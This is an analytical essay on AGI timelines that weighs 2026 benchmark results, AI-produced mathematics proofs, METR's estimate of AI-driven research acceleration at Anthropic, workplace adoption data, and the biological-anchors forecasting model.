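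These results are from the same autumn, so better models can't explain the gap. GDPval provides the necessary files and requires one piece of work, whereas a freelance project can involve many files and several specialised programs. The marking also differs, because a flawed report can win a comparison if the expert's report is worse, but freelance work has to be acceptable to a client, who won't take nine usable drawings if they need ten. The freelance projects were also much longer, averaging about 29 hours.

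Both launch figures are out of date, and newer ones are harder to interpret. OpenAI now uses an internal GDPval v2 with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than its predecessor, but that gain doesn't measure how close the model is to a professional. On Agents' Last Exam, another test of long assignments, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, but Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113.

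OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer through its screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that scores well can use software built for people, which removes one obstacle to office work, but the score is only weak evidence that it can decide what to do with that software.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. The result reflects one small research organisation's idea of good work, but Epoch knew exactly what it wanted from each task, which benchmark designers often don't.

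Most definitions of AGI don't require physical work, though HLMI does. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 did one narrow job, sorting parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, with 96% success. More surprisingly, general models have begun to control robots. On RoboDojo, which simulates a robot with two arms, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, Fable 5.1 27.6% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%. Anthropic says the improvement extends to tasks it never explicitly trained the model on. If so, this is transfer, but Anthropic may still have trained the model on other robot tasks, which is a reasonable guess given such a large jump between neighbouring versions. In Artificial Analysis' robotics preview, Fable 5.2 scored 75, behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first with 79.

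### Is it practice or ability?

Some benchmark scores are wrong because the tests contain errors. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real software bugs, and automatic tests check the results. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. A model that fixed every bug properly could therefore score as low as 84%, and one that scored higher might have done so by remembering what the tests accept. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which exaggerates progress. FrontierMath also needed corrections to 42% of its problems. Errors like these hide progress near the top of the scale.

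Developers can also train towards a benchmark without seeing its questions. Epoch AI acknowledges that this inflates the ECI for some models. It also sees signs that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored twenty times as high as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the benchmark's format became public. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, it improved far less and tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same genre, though he can't tell from his test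 what data Anthropic used. Astra's 99.9% is open to the same doubt, since Astra came out even later.

Even on that reading, there is some transfer. ARC Prize keeps its scored games private, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of their levels. It did this by writing down each game's rules in its own shorthand and planning with them, which a lookup table couldn't do. It remains unclear how different a game can be before the skill stops working.

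A model's score on the day a new kind of test appears is better evidence of transfer than its later scores, because developers have not had time to prepare for the test. The models of early 2026 did badly on this measure. GPT-5.4, which was near the top of the ECI, scored 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test launched. The harness and the squared scoring made this result look worse than it was, but a system with broad ability should still have scored higher on games that untrained people can solve.

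The evidence for the coverage claim is better. Models went from single digits to 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in about sixteen months, and from under 1% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six. If models learned new kinds of work that quickly, it would hardly matter to an employer whether they had generalised or practised. But a program can generate and score thousands of puzzle games for almost nothing, and nobody can do that yet for the freelance projects or for the work that Epoch AI's staff turned down.

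## Discoveries and failures cited in the dispute over a missing ingredient

People who think current AI lacks an ingredient mostly accept that test scores will keep rising, but they think the tests leave out things people do all the time, such as getting better at a job over the first few months. Their opponents point to what AI has done in mathematics since May 2026.

### Four things that may be missing

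The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument about learning on the job in a June 2025 essay. He thinks people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements, whereas a language model starts every session from the same point. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing notes for the next, who has never played and couldn't learn that way however good the notes were. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as people by 2032. On Patel's podcast that October, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy cited the same gap as one reason he thought AGI was about a decade away.

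Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, told Patel in November 2025 that he was puzzled by how well models do on hard tests compared with how they behave in use. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He attributed this to models generalising much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a worse career than a student who did well after 100 hours. On this account, the missing ability is learning from few examples. OpenAI Five, with its 45,000 years of practice at one video game, is an extreme example of a system that lacks it.

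A third candidate for the missing ingredient is originality. In 2023 Patel asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei why models that had memorised so much human knowledge hadn't made any new connections that led to a discovery. Patel argued that a person who knew half as much medicine would surely have noticed something.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the main thing AI lacks is a model of the physical world. He argues that text contains too little information about how things move and respond, and that a system should learn this from video and use it to plan. He still held this view in September 2026, when the magazine Alliancy reported that he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. General models' recent success at controlling simulated robots is some evidence against his view, though simulators leave out much of what makes real objects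 difficult to handle.

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a self-published book, Kriuk (2026) concedes that scale has been "triumphant" at covering many tasks, but calls the result "broader narrow intelligence". In his view, a general system must also adapt to new tasks without human redesign and change its own structure to suit the problem. He thinks scale has made partial progress on the first and almost none on the second. His example is a large language model that meets a problem better suited to a decision tree (a simple program that sorts cases by a series of questions) and remains a language model. But such a model can write and run the code for a decision tree, so it's unclear what it loses by not becoming one, and human brains don't turn into decision trees either. Kriuk's point that people still choose the data, the rewards and often the prompt is stronger.

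Patel, Karpathy and Sutskever made these arguments before AI had solved any famous open problem in mathematics, so they might not all put them the same way now. They could accept the mathematical results and still keep most of their case, because those results are mainly evidence about originality.

### Can developers work around the gaps?

One reply to Patel is that a model can learn without changing its weights. It can keep a long record of its work in its context, the text it can read at once, and save the rest in files. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 once the harness preserved its earlier reasoning, which supports this reply, but the benchmark's puzzle games are short. After a year in a job, an employee knows things that are hard to write down, such as which of a manager's objections matter. A model that relies on notes also has to reread the relevant ones every time.

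A second reply is that practice in enough environments could teach a model how to learn. Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, argued in 2025 that RL resembled pretraining before GPT-3, when developers trained each model for a narrow purpose. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. Mechanize expects RL over thousands of varied environments to produce the same ability. The experiments with varied training tasks give this some support, but most of their test tasks were too similar to the training tasks to settle the question.

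The coverage argument does not require closing the gaps. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers, told Patel in May 2025 that existing algorithms could automate most white-collar work within about five years even if research stalled, because the work is valuable enough to justify collecting data on each job. Patel answered that if progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, because models still could not learn what each job requires.

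Much of this disagreement depends on whether the knowledge a job needs is common to the occupation or specific to the employer. The United States has about a thousand occupations and about six million employers. A large company could build training environments for a thousand occupations, though it would be expensive. Nobody will build them for six million employers, so where most of the necessary knowledge is specific to the employer, a model has to learn it on site or work from notes. Tax preparation probably depends mostly on knowledge common to the occupation, while running a small company's office depends mostly on knowledge specific to that company.

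### Did AI have an original idea?

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system produced a proof that they do if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof settles the two of the problem's four official versions that allow such a force.

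OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company reached its solution. After hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, along with some easier problems. About 100 agents then solved a related question about fluids without viscosity. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used an AI tool to collect each group's most useful insights and share them with the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the start. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed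 by credit controversy* (2026).

OpenAI therefore chose the problem and steered the search, but staff don't claim to have supplied any of the mathematics. This is strong evidence that models can produce something new, but weaker evidence about learning. The agents built on each other's results for days, as one would expect from the reply about notes, but OpenAI also replaced their model with a further trained version during the work. The agents were also inefficient, generating about 130 billion tokens on this problem. A person reading 200 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read that much.

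The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Someone still has to confirm that the code proves the right statement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the result is probably right, but the paper may explain a different proof from the one in Lean.

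Two later results help show what kind of originality is involved. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, the mass gap, is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. A committee of five physicists recruited by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, though they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, saw no obvious obstacles in Balaban's programme and thinks ten people like Balaban would have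 finished it by the 1990s. He sees no such groundwork for the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

According to Witten, the AI mainly did an enormous amount of skilled work following an approach that someone had already laid out. That remarkable ability would automate much research, but critics who talk about original ideas usually mean coming up with the approach.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, looked like a better test of that. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between fields, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a 17-million-line proof in Lean that he had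 developed with an internal version of Claude.

This time a human chose at least the initial direction. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, after which, he says, Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. He admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. The proof is so long and rough that nobody can say yet whether those parts contain a new idea that mathematicians can use elsewhere. A rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, suggests that the problem was within human reach.

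International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claim a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed without any outside force. That claim is much less secure because, at the end of November, nobody outside the team had checked it and it depended on a numerical certificate that the team hadn't released.

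### What 4,000 attempts produced

Individual successes don't show how often a model fails. The best information on failure rates comes from OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 research problems. If each group answers about one problem, the model produced results OpenAI thought worth publishing on roughly 9% of the problems it attempted.

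People helped much less here than with Navier–Stokes. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Outsiders can't check this because the company didn't release the prompts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

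Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised fourteen more. Three withdrawals out of 722 may understate the error rate, because most of the manuscripts had had almost no readers by then, and OpenAI had Lean proofs for many of them but not all. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

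Even if only a quarter of the results interest specialists, that is still a lot of new mathematics for a few hours of computing each, and Patel's 2023 question no longer describes what models can do. But we'd expect training to work best in mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that in 2021 an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of grade-school problems, slightly below a group of children aged nine to twelve. Companies then used mathematics heavily in training because a computer can mark the answers. If the coverage claim is right, we'd expect a similar rise in any field where answers are easy to mark. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

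### Why both sides have good examples

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results in August 2026 as a selection. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noticed that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the company had tried other major problems "without success" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Companies have good reason to publicise the problems they solve, and Anthropic announced the Riemann proof in the week it listed its shares on the Nasdaq.

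The failures that the public hears about are also selected. Critics share the absurd mistakes, and researchers design benchmarks around tasks that current models can't do, because a test that every model passes isn't useful to them.

A list of problems fixed in advance removes part of this bias. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 open problems that Epoch chose, mostly associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a default budget of $300 per problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that AI systems can't have memorised the answers, because the problems are open. In one run with that budget, a system solved 2 of the 68.

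Two out of 68 is 3%, well below the 9% in OpenAI's October release, but the two figures aren't comparable. OpenAI tested a stronger unreleased model on problems of its own choice and accepted proofs in ordinary language. Epoch required proofs in Lean, so a model could find a correct argument and still fail because it couldn't formalise it in time. The list is also biased towards failure, because a problem stays open only if everyone who has tried it has failed, and by 2026 that often included earlier AI models. A model that solves 3% of such a list could still have very high ability for an employer's purposes, but the result does show that AI can't yet solve every problem mathematicians give it.

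First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, is a useful alternative because its ten problems were new to the public but already solved by the experts who drew them from their own research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers the company's attempts at all ten, including the failures.

### Work that nobody can check with a program

Two cases outside mathematics are less favourable to AI, though each is limited as evidence. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Anthropic chose which discovery to announce, and the two sides dispute how much people helped. If the Copenhagen group is right, the case provides little evidence about whether Claude can have original ideas in biology.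 Even on Anthropic's account, it provides little evidence about LeCun's objection, because knowing about enzymes from papers and data doesn't require a model of how objects move.

The other case concerns AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. Humans had chosen the questions, but the agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged both results and rejected them. A second run on one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

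The agents could build the experiments but didn't turn them into research that experts would accept. This bears on one kind of originality, the judgement to know which experiment would answer the question and when a result is interesting. The evidence is only two papers, and experts who have already answered a question in their own way may judge a different answer harshly. Stronger models have also appeared since July. Still, the contrast with mathematics fits the view that models are best at tasks they could practise with reliable marking.

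### How would we test learning on the job?

None of these cases tests Patel's main objection, because in each a model works on one problem and then stops. A benchmark that gives every task to a fresh copy of the model can't test it either. The most relevant evidence is still EBR-bench, Epoch AI's board-game test, in which models struggled to improve with repeated play.

One board game is a narrow basis for a conclusion about jobs. A better test would give a model several weeks of related assignments from one employer, with corrections from colleagues, and then compare its work on later assignments with that of a fresh copy of the same model. The difference would measure what it had learned. To find out whether notes are enough, testers could run the comparison once with only the model's own notes and once with further training on its experience. New human employees would also need to do the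 same assignments, since the claim is about whether models can learn as well as people.

If a model with notes improved about as fast as the new employees, an employer would hardly care that the work made no lasting change to its weights. If it improved on the first day and then levelled off, developers would have to train models separately for each workplace or find a new method of learning. They couldn't use better scores on separate tasks to tell which of these was true.

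## AI at work in companies and in AI research

AI companies get their own models first and use them more heavily than anyone else, so any effect of AI on real work should appear there earliest. Faster AI research would also bring forward the dates in every forecast that assumes progress will continue at its recent pace.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff and some 15 interviews. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and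 headcount, internal surveys and counts of code. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free.

METR studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that benchmark progress in one year roughly matched that of the previous two. After also considering interviews and other data, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

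The estimate depends on models that the public can't use. Including them raised it to 1.9 from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed a fluke as one possible explanation when Claude Mythos Preview first rose above the earlier trend. thezvi concedes that one could still argue from released models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

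METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute still grew and presumably produced much of the underlying progress, but its growth didn't speed up enough to explain the change. METR guesses that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, and AI would be adding the remaining 0.8 times the old rate. METR calls this guess very uncertain, and nobody can test it directly by running Anthropic for a year without Claude. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

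If the guess is roughly right, it weakens one argument for later dates. AI would already be speeding up research without faster growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues ruled this out in their model of a compute slowdown, so the delays they calculated may be too long. METR also saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

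### How secure is the doubling?

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". Members of METR's team disagreed among themselves on some points, so outsiders are relying on a judgement that was difficult even for people with full access to the evidence.

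In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that estimates for the published part range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on which reasonable choices one makes when analysing the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

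The first of these would reduce the acceleration without changing the past year's figures. Suppose Anthropic's score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 afterwards. If the true earlier rate was 13, the acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.5. Unusually slow growth before October 2025 would have a similar effect, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

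AECI also covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Epoch AI gave the same warning about its own finding that progress had sped up, since tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have seen the same gain. This is the most important caveat for the scaling claim, because a company that uses AI to write better training code and build more environments could double its models' rate of progress in software and mathematics while they improve little at management or negotiation. The doubling is therefore better evidence about depth than about breadth, although AI that builds environments cheaply would also help developers cover more jobs.

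Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR had also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In September, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

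The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. A forum post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". In a companion review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (METR, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The interval from the benchmark data, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to show whether Anthropic is above or below 2.

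### Why twelvefold staff don't make a twelvefold company

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had already advised Anthropic to use larger samples and more detailed response options in such surveys.

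People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they used AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why a second experiment, begun in August 2025, didn't produce a reliable update. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed the tasks on which AI helped most, so its estimate of the speedup is probably a lower bound. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and tasks couldn't be timed accurately when developers ran several agents at once.

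Merged code can be counted without relying on self-reports. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain. The Decoder reports that 130 employees surveyed in March gave a median estimate of a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic also considers too high.

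A July note by METR (2026) works out what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher who used to spend only part of the day coding. The simplest version uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use to combine several inputs into one output:

$$\text{uplift} = M^{\beta}$$

Here $M$ is the factor by which code output increases, and $\beta$ is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the researcher gets 2.8 times as much done. If coding took only 30% of the time, the gain would be 1.9 times. The function assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, for instance by letting a researcher try five experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, METR's range is 2.3 to 2.7. The true gain could be higher, because the calculation assumes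 AI helps only with code, or lower, because AI may just write longer programs.

| Evidence | Gain | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Slack polls, October 2026 | about 12 times | each person's own productivity |
| Merged code, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | code per engineer per day |
| Staff survey, March 2026 | 4 times | each person's own output |
| METR's conversion from code | 2.3 to 2.9 times | a researcher's total output |
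| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times | the pace of Anthropic's progress |

The baselines differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The last figure leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025. But even a perfectly measured gain for individuals would be larger than the gain for the company, because a laboratory also needs chips for its experiments, and faster researchers don't make a training run finish sooner. If researchers' work and computing for experiments counted equally, with an exponent of 0.5 each, staff who are four times as productive would double the pace of progress, and staff 12 times as productive would multiply it by 3.5. Nobody knows the real exponents, but on this assumption the March survey fits METR's overall estimate quite well and the October polls don't.

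Some of the extra work is also less valuable than the work people were already doing. Anthropic studied 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that 27% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Such tasks can be useful, but someone would probably have done them already if they had been the most valuable ones available.

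### How much research do the models lead?

Anthropic also tries to measure automation directly. According to the R&D Automation Index it published in September 2026, Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, though people still supervised that work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and a model may be a poor judge of who was leading.

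Even at face value, the 26% figure implies less acceleration than one might expect. If Claude did 26% of the work by itself and people spent all their time on the rest, at their old speed, the company would get about 1.35 times as much done. For output to double, most of the increase would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%. This agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

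On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose what to study. The announcement seems hard to reconcile with Naam's estimate that OpenAI's agents have an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes on real research tasks. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

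The two are compatible, because an assistant can save time without being reliable. Imagine a researcher with a stream of six-hour tasks who gives each one to an agent first. Suppose that the agent succeeds 35% of the time, the rate OpenAI estimated in October for tasks of four to eight hours, and that the researcher needs half an hour to check the result. The average task then takes

$$0.5 + 0.65 \times 6 = 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

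of the researcher's time, and output rises by more than a third although the agent usually fails. The true saving could be larger, if people can repair failed attempts or run several agents at once. It could also be smaller. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of this length had needed some human intervention.

A laboratory can get a substantial speedup from models that can't work unsupervised for an afternoon, so a speedup is a poor test of whether AI is general. The gain depends on the researcher being able to recognise a bad result in half an hour, and that depends on the work as much as on the model.

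### More code, few more releases

Outside the AI companies, the effects are again easiest to see in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. The downloads are weak evidence about AI's ability, since people have only so much use for new software however good it is. The gap between coding activity and releases is more informative, because it shows that something other than writing code, such as deciding what to build or testing it, now limits how much developers finish.

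Technical workers report moderate gains from AI. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable as it would otherwise be. METR has doubts about even this estimate, for the same reasons it distrusts Anthropic's polls.

Companies are adopting AI more slowly than the models are improving. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of US firms using AI, measured by an unchanged Census question, had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half of firms would use it in 2031. Counting firms understates adoption among workers, because most firms are tiny. Larger companies are further along. McKinsey found that 40% of those with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting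 any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

AI companies' revenue is growing very fast but is still small relative to the world economy. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September 2026. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. If both figures are right, customers are paying the two companies about $135 billion a year, or about a thousandth of world output. A system that could do most office work at a fraction of the cost of human workers would presumably earn far more once firms had worked out how to use it.

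Employment has changed mainly for the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. Beginners often do the well-specified parts of a job while someone senior checks the result, so we'd expect a capable but unreliable system to replace them first. Other factors could also contribute to the gap, such as employers overestimating what AI can do now.

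### Slow adoption or narrow ability?

One explanation for the low adoption figures is that models already have fairly general ability and most firms haven't caught up. The best models of 2026 are months old, while companies take years to change how they buy software, divide up work and assign responsibility for mistakes. On this view, the growth in revenue shows how fast firms are catching up. The other explanation is that models remain much better at software and other checkable work than at the rest of paid work, so many firms have little reason to adopt them quickly.

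Heavy users of AI are better evidence than firms that don't use it, because slow adoption and narrow ability would both leave many firms without AI. Developers who produced far more code with AI tools released only somewhat more software. Anthropic has the best access to its own models, expert staff and strong reasons to automate its research, yet Claude led only about a quarter of that research in August. None of the models that Epoch AI tried on its own staff's work was good enough. These users were not slow to try AI, so their results fit narrow ability better than slow adoption.

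Even heavy users, though, may be getting less from the models than they could, because a company can adopt a tool in a week but need years to reorganise around it. Software teams still have the managers, review procedures and release schedules that suited a time when code was expensive to write. McKinsey's flat profit figure could mean that agents don't help much, or that companies are paying for reorganisation now and will see the benefit later. If the second explanation is right, profits and releases should rise at early adopters over the next few years, even if they keep using today's models.

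Both explanations are probably partly right, but narrow ability seems to better explain the disappointing results among heavy users. That ability is changing, however. Claude's share of research leadership rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, in a field where developers can train on their own daily work and see quickly whether an experiment succeeded. If the coverage claim is right, similar rises should follow in other occupations once developers train for them. So far there is little evidence to test that prediction, because almost all the careful measurements of AI at work concern people who write software.

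## Models that calculate a date

Timeline models calculate a date from evidence about compute, benchmarks and AI research. The forecaster chooses a milestone, estimates how much effective compute (or what score on a capability index) it requires, and projects how fast that quantity will grow. Most of the recent models then add the effect of AI speeding up AI research. If a milestone requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI reaches the milestone in three years. If AI's help raises that growth to thirtyfold a year, it takes about two.

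Forecasters can measure past growth, but until someone builds a general intelligence, they can only guess what it requires. The models differ most in how forecasters make that guess.

### Anchors from biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the best-known early model, usually called biological anchors. Her milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the compute needed to train it in several ways:

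- The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain does while growing up. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, thirty years comes to about $10^{24}$ operations.
- The evolution anchor is the computation done by all animals' nervous systems over the history of evolution, about $10^{41}$ operations.
- Three neural-network anchors start from a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and use scaling laws to estimate how much training it needs. They differ in how long the network must act before it finds out how well it did, from seconds to years.
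- The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

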